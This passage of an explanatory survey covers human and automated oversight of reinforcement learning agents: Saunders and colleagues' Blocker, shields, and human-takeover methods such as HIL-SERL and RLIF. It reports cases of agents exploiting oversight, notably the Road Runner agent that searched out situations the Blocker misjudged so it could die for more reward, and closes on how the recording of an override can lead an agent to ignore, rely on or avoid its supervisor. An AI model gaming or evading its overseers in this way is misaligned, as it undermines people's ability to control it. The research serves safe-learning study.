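The system recorded every state and proposed action, and whether the person had blocked the action. Saunders and colleagues used these records to train a *Blocker*, an image classifier that scores each proposed action based on the screen and blocks any that score above a threshold. A low threshold catches more catastrophes but also stops more harmless actions, so they suggest starting very low and raising it until the agent can learn the game. The Blocker then replaced the person for another 12 to 24 hours of play at normal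 speed.

Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers had to declare some:

| Game | Declared catastrophe | What happened to a blocked action | Catastrophes under the Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | The Blocker moved the paddle up instead | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The Blocker removed the shot and kept the movement | None |
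| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | The agent had to choose again | About 1 per 10,000 frames |

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. In Road Runner, the rate was about 1 per 200 frames, 50 times the rate with the Blocker. Agents learned to play Pong and Space Invaders well despite the blocking. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained with, including one that had been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

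Saunders and colleagues tested whether the blocking was necessary or large penalties would be enough, by training agents that a person blocked at first but that afterwards received only penalties. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could win in an episode, so a catastrophe could never increase its total reward. In Space Invaders, the learning algorithm reduced every reward to +1 or −1, which ruled out such a large penalty and makes that comparison weaker. Agents trained this way caused far fewer catastrophes than unsupervised ones, but the rate did not appear to be heading for zero in any of the games.

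The likely reason is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses something it learned earlier as it trains on newer data. An agent that successfully avoids the forbidden zone stops receiving examples of what happens there. To test this, the researchers took a Pong agent under the Blocker's supervision and counted how many catastrophes it attempted per episode, with learning switched on or off:

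| How the agent chooses | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, according to its policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Always taking the most probable action made things worse while the agent was still learning, which suggests that random choice was not to blame. Switching off learning helped whether the agent chose randomly or always took the most probable action. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and 0.3. A reviewer who leaves once the agent seems well behaved therefore takes a considerable risk if the agent is still learning, whereas the Blocker stayed in place throughout.

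Road Runner was harder because the agent could raise its score by dying. If it dies at the right moment on Level 1, it repeats part of the level and scores more than it would on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. The agent is therefore in effect searching by trial and error for situations that the Blocker misjudges. An early version of the Blocker worked for about 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it, and the death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent.

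The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in their 20,000 labelled frames, then retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Human labelling errors therefore seem to have caused much of the problem, which is encouraging because they were quick to fix. But the lower rate is still 100 deaths in a million frames, and nobody knew in advance which mistakes mattered.

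### What the oversight costs

Saunders and colleagues give a simple formula for the human time needed to train a Blocker:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time a person needs per observation, N is the number of catastrophe examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations the person has to view per example. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, N was 120 and ρ was 166, which gives 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

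The total was this low because an agent that is new to Pong very often enters the forbidden zone near the bottom of the screen. After 200,000 frames the agent had learned to stay away, and ρ had risen to around 100,000. If the person had started with an agent that already avoided the zone this well, collecting the same 120 examples to train the classifier would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds. That is about 111 days of uninterrupted watching, or 333 eight-hour working days.

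This is an awkward result for vetting, because the better the agent already behaves, the more labelling it takes to build a replacement for its reviewer. The way the agent explores can also increase the labelling needed. In Space Invaders, once the person had blocked the agent from shooting the left-hand barrier, it hid to the left of that barrier and rarely went under the others. The researchers estimated that they would have needed 70 hours of labelling to see enough of the other barriers. They avoided this by starting some episodes in the middle or on the right of the screen.

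No such trick was available for Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from. Agents of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges. At 0.8 seconds per frame, a person would have to watch for two and a half years without sleep. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their implementation would not scale to such games. They proposed, among other remedies, classifiers that need fewer examples and agents that deliberately seek out catastrophes early on, perhaps in a simulation, so that the person sees many of them in a short time. More capable agents need fewer frames to learn a game, but they also learn to avoid catastrophes sooner, so using them could either increase or reduce the human time required.

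The catastrophes in the three games were also easier to prevent than those in many real tasks. The researchers chose only ones that the person could prevent at the last moment, such as by moving the paddle up just before it entered the zone. But the decisive mistake in losing a point in Pong may come hundreds of frames earlier, when no single action looks catastrophic, so a reviewer who judges one action at a time needs some way to look ahead.

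### Shields

A *shield* is a program that vets actions by looking ahead to what they could lead to. Before training, a person writes down what must never happen and supplies a rough model of how the environment can behave. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought the idea into reinforcement learning. It expresses the rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "at the next step", and uses an algorithm to work out which actions are safe in each state.

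Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. When the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second. Whether it is open or closed, 0 to 1 litres flow out per second. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The agent's task is to save energy without being told how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

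The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres because the valve must then stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres can flow in while none flows out. Opening it at 94 litres breaks no rule at that moment but could fill the tank. Similarly, closing the valve at 3 litres could leave the tank dry three seconds later, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4.

To find these limits, the algorithm treats the problem as a game between the controller and an environment that may do anything the model permits. It identifies all the states from which the controller can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action only if every possible result is one of these states. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that this is the least restrictive shield, since each forbidden action could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model. The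 calculation for the tank took less than a second.

The guarantee holds only if the environment behaves as modelled. If the real inlet could deliver 3 litres per second, the shield would still allow three seconds of flow starting from 93 litres, and the tank would overflow. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, but argue that it is unavoidable because without a model one cannot know which actions are safe in which state. A human reviewer also has a model, but nobody can check it because it is in the reviewer's head.

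In the experiments, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones and usually learned faster. In a simulation of driving round a block, a shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield enforced two rules about when the submarine may surface, and the score was about the same with and without it.

### Restricting the choice or correcting it

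A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, while a *post-posed* shield replaces the agent's choice if it is unsafe. Only the post-posed shield vets actions in the strict sense, but both let the reviewer control which actions reach the environment.

With a preemptive shield, the agent in effect learns a smaller task without the unsafe actions. It never proposes anything unsafe, so there is no blocked action to assign a reward to. A post-posed shield corrects actions after the agent proposes them, so the designer must decide what reward a blocked action gets, and what the learner records affects the values it learns. However, a post-posed shield also works with an agent that has finished training and has no information about the shield. Correction also suits a human reviewer better, since a person can judge one proposal much faster than they can list every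 acceptable action.

Alshiekh and colleagues refine correction by having the agent submit several actions in order of preference, and the shield executes the first safe one. The agent can then update its estimates for all the rejected actions at once. In a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent, the agent found the best path only when it ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrections.

They also show that learning algorithms with a convergence guarantee keep it under either kind of shield. Under correction, this requires that the rule for choosing a replacement when the agent offers no safe action stay the same over time. A program can easily meet this condition, but the proof no longer applies if a person steers left one day and brakes another day in the same situation.

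*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compares three ways to prevent unsafe actions on a simulated quadrotor that had to hold its position, using five learning algorithms with ten runs each. *Masking* restricts the agent's choice beforehand, while the other two correct an unsafe choice. *Replacement* swaps it for a random safe action, and *projection* swaps it for the nearest safe one. All three prevented every safety violation. Replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened least. Adding a penalty for each correction improved both replacement and projection enough to beat the average of the unprotected agents.

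Surprisingly, a random safe action did better than the nearest one. Random replacement makes the agent explore the whole safe range, whereas projection keeps sending it to the edge. Projection also turns many different unsafe proposals into the same safe action, so the learner cannot distinguish slightly unsafe proposals from very unsafe ones, a related weakness that *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) analyses. Masking's poor result is less informative because the quadrotor's controls are continuous, and Krasowski and colleagues had to devise a simple mask that may also exclude some safe actions.

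When the shield is introduced also matters. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compares agents trained under a shield with agents that received one only after training. It finds that a shield added late can interfere more harmfully, because the agent may have built its whole strategy on actions the shield forbids. Agents trained with the shield learned a near-optimal strategy within its limits.

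### Shields that learn from data

The model is still hard to obtain, and much of the recent research tries to learn it from data. Where a model is available, shielding is now fairly routine. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that calculates a shield once, before training, and applies it as a mask at every step. In its lava gridworlds, where the agent can slip, shielded agents reached a high reward early with only a few violations. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

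In most applications nobody knows how likely the agent is to slip, and estimating this from how often it has slipped so far can make a risky move look safe. If the agent tries a move beside the lava ten times and never slips, the observed frequency is zero, so a shield built on it will treat the move as perfectly safe. But ten safe attempts in a row can also happen when the slip probability is 30%.

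In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues therefore calculate a range for each probability and build the shield for the worst case in that range. Their formula, applied to a single transition at 95% confidence, gives an upper limit on the probability of an unsafe outcome of about 31% after ten safe attempts and about 0.4% after 1,000. The shield is strict at first and loosens as data accumulate.

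It also keeps a running budget for the probability of breaking the rule. If the remaining budget is 5% and an action leads to one of two equally likely states, the agent may set aside 2% for one and 8% for the other, because the average is still 5%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the true probabilities lie within the calculated ranges, no policy the shield allows exceeds the budget.

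In their experiments, shields built on observed frequencies often broke the required safety level when data were scarce, while the robust shields maintained it. The robust shields earned less reward at first, and in one version of Pacman the smallest samples were too small to build one. The researchers checked each trained agent on only 15 episodes, so the case for the method rests mainly on the proof. The method also needs samples of every action in every relevant state, including the dangerous ones. The researchers took these samples from a simulator.

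*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) does without that separate round of sampling. The system is given the possible transitions but not their probabilities, which it estimates while the agent trains. It recalculates the shield every 1,000 episodes. A cautious shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show an action to be safe, so the system lets the agent bypass the shield whenever it explores at random, which happens on 5% of steps. This makes training somewhat less safe but produces a better shield later.

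The amount of reward lost to shielding varied a lot among the five test environments. In one, the agent chooses at the start between a safe road and a more rewarding road with a risk of accidents. Unshielded agents took the risky road, earned 9.57 on average and ended up in an unsafe state in 40.1% of episodes. With the adaptive shield, they earned 5.12 and had no accidents. In another, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, and the unshielded agent's final policy crashed 99.2% of the time. The adaptive shield reduced this to about 4%, but the reward fell from 30.35 to 8.27. A shield given the true probabilities was about as safe and earned 19.86, so more than half of the lost reward was due to the adaptive shield's lack of that information.

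A reviewer may also need to look far ahead. Each of the two roads is 100 steps long. When Brorholt and colleagues let the shield look ahead 75 steps or fewer, it allowed the risky road, and the accident rate was 40.1%, the same as without a shield. When it looked ahead 100 steps, it blocked that road and the accidents stopped. A person approving each step along the risky road would face the same problem, because the important decision was the first one.

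Shields still need someone to state the rule, but for many robot tasks nobody can write down exactly what counts as going wrong. *UniIntervene* (2026) describes a learned model that reviews the actions of robots training in the real world. At each step, it predicts what will happen next and estimates the value of the robot's proposed action. If the recent trend in these values looks bad enough, it overrides the robot with a short sequence of recovery movements learned by imitating successful recoveries in earlier data. If the recovery fails, a person can take over.

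## The person takes over while the agent is running

Under takeover, the person steps in only when something starts to go wrong and then hands control back, so they don't have to approve every action. The learner also gets examples of how to recover from its own mistakes, which recorded demonstrations seldom contain.

### How copying errors add up

Behavioural cloning gives the agent examples only for states the person visited. Suppose the agent picks a wrong action with probability ε in those states and, in the worst case, at every step after its first mistake.

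By step t, the agent has had t chances to slip, so the probability that it is acting wrongly at that step is at most tε. Adding this up over a task of T steps limits the expected number of wrong steps to

ε + 2ε + 3ε + … + Tε = εT(T + 1)/2

With ε = 0.001, the limit is about 5 wrong steps in a task of 100 steps and about 20 in a task of 200. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the limit, even though the agent copies the person just as accurately.

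DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, keeps the expected number of wrong steps from growing with the square of the run's length by changing which states the person labels. The agent first learns from demonstrations and then runs the task itself. The person labels each state it visited with the action they would have taken. The agent retrains on the demonstrations and the new labels together, and the cycle repeats. If the agent then acts wrongly with probability ε in the states it visits by itself, the expected number of wrong steps in a run of T steps is εT. With ε = 0.001, that is 0.1 for 100 steps and 0.2 for 200.

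This growth is linear only if the agent reaches a low ε over a wider range of states, which takes more labels, and if its mistakes can be repaired. If a typical mistake takes u steps to undo, the agent loses about uεT steps in total. After a step into lava, the whole rest of the task is lost, so u can be as large as T and the total loss can again grow with the square of T. DAgger does nothing to prevent such a step during training, because the person labels the states the agent visits but does not steer.

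### Letting the person decide when to take control

Labelling is awkward on a moving machine. A driver would have to state how far they would turn the wheel at each moment while the agent steers. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) call this unnatural for time-sensitive tasks such as robotics and driving, and describe HG-DAgger (Kelly and colleagues, 2018) as the more user-friendly alternative. In HG-DAgger, the person takes the wheel whenever they judge that the agent is doing badly, and their actions while in control become the new training examples. The person therefore decides when to intervene, a decision that systems such as UniIntervene leave to a program.

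HG-DAgger still learns by imitation, so the agent learns to copy the person's interventions even when they are clumsy. It also doesn't learn from the agent's own steps, including those that went well. Reinforcement learning can use both the person's steps and the agent's, provided there is a reward.

### How HIL-SERL works

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, the best-known system of this kind, which was built for real robot arms. HIL-SERL learns each task from camera images, starting with a pretrained image network but no knowledge of the task.

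To set up the reward, the person first steers the robot through the task and collects about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of anything else, which takes around five minutes. A classifier trained on these examples then gives the agent a positive reward when the task is complete and zero otherwise. The classifier is usually more than 95% accurate, and the person can add examples of cases it misclassifies. Next, the person records 20 to 30 demonstrations.

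Training then begins on the robot. The person watches and can take over at any step with a SpaceMouse, a 3D mouse that steers the arm. They may do so several times in one attempt. In tasks that involve contact, a separate low-level controller limits how hard the arm can push, so the person isn't the only protection against random exploratory movements.

Like the drone system of Arabneydi and colleagues, HIL-SERL keeps two stores of past transitions:

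| Transitions | Demonstration store | RL store |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations recorded before training | Yes | No |
| The person's steps during a takeover | Yes | Yes |
| The agent's own steps | No | Yes |

Each training batch is drawn half from the demonstration store and half from the RL store, so at least half of it is human data, even late in training when the person rarely intervenes. The learner also samples corrections more often because they are in both stores. Suppose the demonstration store holds 2,000 demonstrated steps and 1,000 correction steps, while the RL store holds 20,000 steps, including the same corrections. The learner then samples each correction nearly eight times as often as one of the agent's own steps.

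The off-policy update estimates action values much as Q-learning does and shifts the policy towards actions with higher values. The agent learns from what the person did and what happened next, so it can later choose a better action instead of copying the correction. Discounting makes later rewards worth less, which also gives the agent an incentive to finish faster than a slow human demonstration.

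Luo and colleagues found that the agent improved faster when the person made specific corrections and otherwise let it explore. They warn against repeatedly taking over for long stretches that end in success, because this inflates the value estimates early in training and can make learning unstable.

### What HIL-SERL achieved

HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 evaluation trials on each of twelve tasks, including inserting a memory card, fitting a car dashboard panel with two arms and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. Training took between 1 and 2.5 hours for eleven of the tasks and 6 hours for the twelfth, fitting a timing belt over pulleys.

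The main comparison was with HG-DAgger, given the same number of demonstrations and episodes and a similar number of takeovers. Six of the tasks show the range of results:

| Task | HIL-SERL training time | HG-DAgger success | HG-DAgger time per attempt | HIL-SERL time per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping a cable | 1.25 h | 95% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Handing over an object | 2.5 h | 79% | 16.1 s | 13.6 s |
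| Fitting a dashboard panel | 2 h | 41% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Fitting the top of an IKEA shelf | 1 h | 35% | 8.9 s | 2.4 s |
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 h | 2% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |

The published average for the imitation baseline is 49.7%, but this includes two fast tasks, Jenga whipping and flipping an object in a pan, for which the baseline was plain cloning without takeovers. The average for the ten tasks that used HG-DAgger is 54.2%. The comparison matches the human data, but HIL-SERL also had the success classifier and learned from the agent's own steps. It therefore measures how much a reward and practice add to the same human effort, and in most tasks they added a great deal.

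On the tasks that Luo and colleagues plotted, the intervention rate fell to 0% during training under HIL-SERL but did not fall consistently under HG-DAgger. Takeovers under HIL-SERL also shifted from long stretches of steering to short corrections.

To test how much the corrections mattered, Luo and colleagues removed them from three tasks and increased the demonstrations to 200. Success fell to 48% for the memory card and to zero for the dashboard, but stayed at 100% for flipping the object. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, the robot failed every time on all three. The robot therefore needed corrections on tasks where it had to keep adjusting to what it saw, but not for a quick flip. In the Jenga task, it learned from 30 demonstrations and its own practice, without corrections, because correcting a whip in mid-swing is impractical.

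### Learning from the decision to take over

HIL-SERL's reward comes from a success classifier, and a takeover itself carries no penalty. In RLIF, Luo and colleagues instead discard the task reward and give the agent −1 for the step just before each takeover and 0 for every other step. The agent then learns to avoid being interrupted, using off-policy reinforcement learning.

The idea behind RLIF is that people often notice a mistake more easily than they can fix it. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision shows the car very little about good driving. HG-DAgger would teach the car to brake hard at the last moment. RLIF teaches it to avoid situations where the driver has to brake, because the −1 for the intervention spreads backwards through the value estimates, as any reward does.

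This works only if takeovers say something about the quality of the agent's actions. Luo and colleagues assume that the person intervenes with a high probability β, such as 0.95, when

Q_ref(s, person's action) > Q_ref(s, agent's action) + δ

and with probability 1 − β otherwise. Q_ref represents the person's judgement of actions, which may be much better than their steering. The threshold δ is the size of mistake they tolerate. In the lava grid with δ = 0.5, stepping right from square 33 is 201 worse than a safe move, so the person intervenes 95% of the time. Choosing a route worth 0.84 over one worth 0.86 draws a takeover only 5% of the time, the same as making no mistake at all. The agent would learn to avoid lava but not to take the shorter route. For the same reason, a person using RLIF has to interrupt a robot that merely stands still, or it may learn that doing nothing is safe.

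The theory limits how far the learned policy's return can fall below the best possible one:

shortfall ≤ min(V\* − V_ref, V\* − V_exp) + δε / (1 − γ)

V\* is the best possible return, V_ref is the return of the policy behind the person's judgement, and V_exp is the return of the person's own steering. ε measures how often the learned policy departs from those two. The limit for DAgger has V\* − V_exp in place of the minimum. Suppose V\* is 100, V_ref is 90 and V_exp is 15. With δ = 0.1, ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, the last term is 2, so the limit is 12 for RLIF and 87 for DAgger.

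However, the stated rule doesn't fully support this advantage. It compares the agent's action with the person's own, so an agent that steers as badly as the person triggers no extra takeovers. Suppose a single state has two actions, with rewards 1 and 0, and the person recognises the better action but always performs the worse one. Neither action is worse than the person's, so the penalties can't distinguish them. To get the full benefit of good judgement, the person has to intervene whenever they recognise a better action, even one they couldn't perform themselves.

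In simulation, RLIF did much better than this worst case. The table shows the results with the least skilled simulated experts, on a scale where 100 is the score of a reference expert:

| Task | Expert's own score | RLIF | RLIF with random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | About 10 | 64.0 | 28.3 | 28.5 |
| Two-legged walking | About 20 | 102.9 | 19.1 | 11.9 |
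| One-legged hopping | About 15 | 108.0 | 75.1 | 25.2 |

The random takeovers show how much the timing matters. RLIF also did worse as the experimenters made Q_ref less accurate, so it tolerates a person who steers badly much better than one who misjudges when to take over. Its lead was usually smaller with skilled experts. With the best walking expert, a version of HG-DAgger with random takeovers scored 112.7, slightly higher than RLIF's 109.0.

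These simulated experts compared the agent's next action with their own before deciding whether to take over. A person beside a moving robot can't do that, so a test with a real person and robot arm is important evidence. The arm learned in 20 minutes to fit a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, with 100% success. It also learned to unfold a cloth, a task for which a reward is hard to program, with 95% success.

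### Blame for the steps before a takeover

RLIF puts the whole penalty on one step, but the mistake may have come earlier. Several systems from 2026 distribute the penalty more carefully across steps and also keep a reward for the task itself.

The simplest method penalizes a fixed window of steps before a takeover. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) subtracts 0.05 from the reward for the last step before a takeover, 0.03 for the one before it and 0.018 for the one before that. It does this only for the first two takeovers in an episode, so the total penalty is below 0.2, compared with a reward of 10 for success. On an easy peg-insertion task, the full system reached 100% success in 8 minutes. Without the penalty, it had reached 92% after 30 minutes and still needed frequent help.

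A fixed window before the takeover can count good steps as bad or miss a much earlier mistake. PACT, introduced in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), is meant to identify the bad steps. It is an addition to HIL-SERL for episodes in which the agent makes a mistake, the person rescues it and the task succeeds. In these episodes, ordinary value learning gives the mistake some credit for the success.

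PACT first trains a model on 20 demonstrations to estimate task progress from camera images and the arm's position. After an episode with a takeover, it looks for a point where estimated progress drops by more than 0.045 within four steps. The suspect segment runs from there until progress recovers or the person takes over. PACT then compares the estimated values of the person's action and the agent's action at the takeover. If the agent's action has the higher value, which contradicts the person's decision, PACT lowers the learning targets in the suspect segment. The reduction rises from about 5% of the difference between the two values at the start of the segment to the full difference at the end. PACT also moves the policy directly towards the person's action and away from the rejected one.

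Liu and colleagues compared PACT with HIL-SERL on five tasks using a real robot arm:

| Average over five tasks | HIL-SERL | PACT |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 58.0% | 82.5% |
| Intervention rate | 47.1% | 32.3% |
| Training time | 80.7 min | 63.0 min |

The largest gain was on the hardest task, moving a component from one peg to another, where success rose from 10% to 62.5%. On the suspect segments, HIL-SERL's value estimates were 0.019 to 0.114 above the return that followed, while PACT's were 0.042 to 0.152 below it and farther from it in four of the five tasks. Since that return includes the person's rescue, PACT's lower estimates may still be closer to what the agent would achieve alone. The progress model can also make errors on tasks that involve repeated movements or temporary steps backwards.

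A person who takes over a humanoid robot may need time to adjust before they can help. *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics and several universities, describes an operator who controls the robot's whole body through motion capture. A supervisor pauses the robot's policy while the operator matches its posture, but even skilled operators then hesitate or pull back a hand. ROVE therefore places its penalty of −500 at the end of this adjustment period instead of at the takeover, so that the hesitation is treated as part of the failure and only the recovery that follows counts as good behaviour.

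Moving the penalty to the start of the takeover, with other settings equal, lowered success at erasing a whiteboard from 65% to 50%. With 20 trials per policy, that is a difference of three successes, so the evidence for this choice is weak.

### How closely to follow a correction

A design must also specify how the learner uses the person's own actions. Two of the 2026 studies found that copying them can make a policy worse. In the ROVE experiments, HG-DAgger performed worse than a policy trained only on demonstrations, and the robot often copied the operators' hesitation. In *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a policy's success rate at plugging in a phone charger fell from 90.0% to 63.3% after further training with DAgger.

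One remedy is to train the agent on both an imperfect reward and imperfect corrections. In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024) have a person review recordings, so there is no time pressure, and correct an action where they see a better one. Training raises the estimated value of the person's chosen action until it exceeds every alternative by a set margin, then continues with the ordinary reward as well. Jiang and colleagues argue that the reward and the person tend to be wrong in different states, so each can reduce the harm done by the other.

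ROVE instead rates the operator's actions by their estimated results before learning from them. It starts with a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A separate network estimates the value of each state, giving more weight to the better outcomes in the data. ROVE labels the 30% of movements that most improve on this estimate as good and the rest as bad. It trains the policy on both and steers it towards good movements when the robot runs. Over three rounds of practice and takeovers, success rose from 45.0% to 80.0% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread into a toaster.

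BEE distinguishes between parts of a single correction, since the person may be precise about one joint and careless about another. Zhao and colleagues train a model to predict both the correction and its variability in each dimension of the movement. The policy is penalized more for departing from the predicted correction where people are consistent. In the charger task, variability differed about threefold across the arm's seven joints. The penalty divides the squared departure by the variance, so the same departure is penalized about nine times as heavily on the most consistent joint as on the least consistent one.

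BEE adds a small learned adjustment to a frozen vision-language-action model. Its success rate averaged 91.2% over three real tasks and one simulated task, compared with 38.8% for the model alone. RLT, a similar method that replaces the model's proposal with the person's correction in its training data, averaged 57.5%. The intervention rate was 30.5% for BEE and 49.0% for RLT.

*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Tsinghua University, uses successful human experience to estimate the value of human-like actions, and penalises the learner for estimating a lower value. It also draws a "fence" around actions similar to those people have taken. Training pulls the policy back when it goes outside the fence, but inside it the policy can pursue higher values without being penalised for differing from the person. ReF-HIL achieved between 91.7% and 100% success on five tasks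 and reached 90% after 18 to 63 minutes of training. The fence was not always useful, since removing it raised success at fitting a gear from 95% to 100%.

The results of ReF-HIL and Res-HIL seem to conflict over direct copying. When Luo and colleagues added a copying penalty inside the fence, success at routing a cable was 45% after about 70 minutes, compared with 90% without the penalty. In Res-HIL, by contrast, copying was the most important component. Res-HIL keeps a cloned policy frozen and learns an adjustment to add to its actions:

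executed action = cloned policy's action + learned adjustment

When the person takes over, the adjustment is trained directly to match the difference between their action and the cloned policy's action. Without this target, success on the easy peg task was only 20% after 30 minutes.

Timing probably explains much of the conflict. In the cable test, the policies with and without the copying penalty needed less help over time at a similar rate early on, and differed only later. The peg task was over in 8 minutes, so it tested only the early stage. Copying corrections may therefore speed up early learning but limit the agent once it could improve on the person. The evidence is thin because the cable comparison used a single training run for each version.

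### Why HIL-SERL scores lower as a baseline

HIL-SERL achieved 100% on every task in its own paper, yet it does far worse when other researchers use it for comparison:

| Study | HIL-SERL's success | Training given to HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues (HIL-SERL) | 100% on all twelve tasks | 1 to 2.5 hours, and 6 hours for one task |
| Liu and colleagues (PACT) | 85%, 73%, 67%, 55% and 10% | 23 to 143 minutes |
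| Iavorskaia and colleagues (Res-HIL) | 100%, 94%, 84%, 0% and 0% | 20 minutes for the easiest task, 45 for the others |
| Zhao and colleagues (BEE) | 0% on both tasks tested | 25 or 70 episodes, after 20 episodes of corrections |
| Luo and colleagues (ReF-HIL) | 16.7%, 6.7%, 1.7%, 0% and 0% | The same demonstrations and update schedule as ReF-HIL |

Training time is part of the reason. Every task in the original paper took at least an hour of training, whereas the Res-HIL comparison stopped after 45 minutes at most. But time can't explain the 10% in the PACT study, where HIL-SERL had trained for well over two hours.

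The tasks also became longer. In the original paper, a trained robot took between 2.4 and 13.6 seconds per attempt on the tasks with reported times. The researchers divided the longest jobs, assembling a shelf and a computer motherboard, into short tasks with separate policies and linked them with scripted movements. The real-world tasks in the BEE study last 30 to 60 seconds. In the Res-HIL study, HIL-SERL scored zero on two tasks, both of which required a single policy to route a cable around an obstacle and then plug it in. When the reward comes only at the end, an agent is far less likely to reach it by itself in a longer task.

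Some methods compared with HIL-SERL also had a head start. BEE begins with a model that had already learned each task from 200 to 900 demonstrations, while HIL-SERL's policy started from scratch. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a few dozen episodes are far too few for a policy that starts from scratch. In their tests, the operator controlled the robot more than 90% of the time under HIL-SERL. This is close to the long takeovers that HIL-SERL's developers warn against, so HIL-SERL's low scores may partly reflect how the operator had to use the system. Res-HIL's head start was smaller. Its cloned policies used the same 20 demonstrations as HIL-SERL, but they succeeded in 28% to 70% of attempts before any practice.

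HIL-SERL's score on the lid-fitting task in the Res-HIL study depends on the definition of success. The robot had to fit a lid into an opening one edge at a time, but HIL-SERL's policy sometimes pushed it straight through. Iavorskaia and colleagues counted this as a failure because it could damage the parts. Counting those attempts as successes would raise the score from 84% to 100%.

The ReF-HIL results are the hardest to explain. HIL-SERL did worse than HG-DAgger on all five tasks, the reverse of the original finding, although both methods had the same 20 demonstrations. On the task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, with at most 15 seconds per attempt, HG-DAgger reached 86.7% and HIL-SERL 16.7%. Luo and colleagues used the public code for both methods but adapted it to their own robot, and many parts of HIL-SERL can work less well after such a change, including the success classifier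 and the operator's habits. There is good evidence that the newer methods learn faster when training time is short. No one has tested whether they would keep their lead if HIL-SERL had several hours to train and its own developers operated it.

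## What an override teaches the learner

After an override, the learner must attribute the result to either the action the agent proposed or the one that was executed. HIL-SERL attributes it to the person's action, whereas the pruning program of Abel and colleagues assigns a penalty to the agent's proposal. This choice can determine whether the agent ignores its supervisor, relies on the supervisor or avoids being supervised.

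### Four ways to record an override

Krasowski and colleagues list four records that a learner can keep. Suppose the agent stands on square 33 of the lava grid and proposes to step right into the lava. The supervisor moves it up instead, and it goes on to reach the goal. Without discounting, a safe move is worth 1, so the four records lead to these estimates:

| What the learner stores | Its estimate for stepping right |
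|---|---|
| The proposed action and the actual result | 1, the same as for a safe move |
| The proposed action, the actual result and a penalty of 5 | −4 |
| The executed action and the actual result | Unchanged, because the record is about moving up |
| Both the penalised proposal and the executed action | −4, with a separate estimate of 1 for moving up |

Storing the proposal without a penalty is dangerous here because the agent learns that proposing a move into lava works as well as proposing a safe one, which is true only while someone is there to correct it. Storing the executed action avoids this error but teaches the agent nothing about lava.

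Krasowski and colleagues expect on-policy learners to do better with the proposed action, because their updates assume that the action came from the current policy. They expect the executed action to suit off-policy learners. This advice is about learning accurately. It doesn't address how the agent will come to treat its supervisor, which also depends on whether the overrides help or hinder the agent. Overrides near the lava rescue it, but a supervisor can also reduce its reward.

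### A short road past a supervisor

Suppose an agent can reach its destination by two roads. The short road takes two actions and passes a supervisor's post. When the agent proposes to drive on from the post, the supervisor stops it half the time, which ends the episode with a reward of 0. Otherwise the agent drives on and earns 10. The long road has no supervisor and earns 10 on the fourth action. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the long road is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29 at the start.

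The value of the short road depends on the learner:

- Q-learning on executed actions keeps separate estimates for driving on (10) and stopping (0). Its update uses the higher one, so the short road is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.
- Sarsa on executed actions uses whichever action actually came next. That was driving on half the time and stopping half the time, so the short road is worth 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0) = 4.5.
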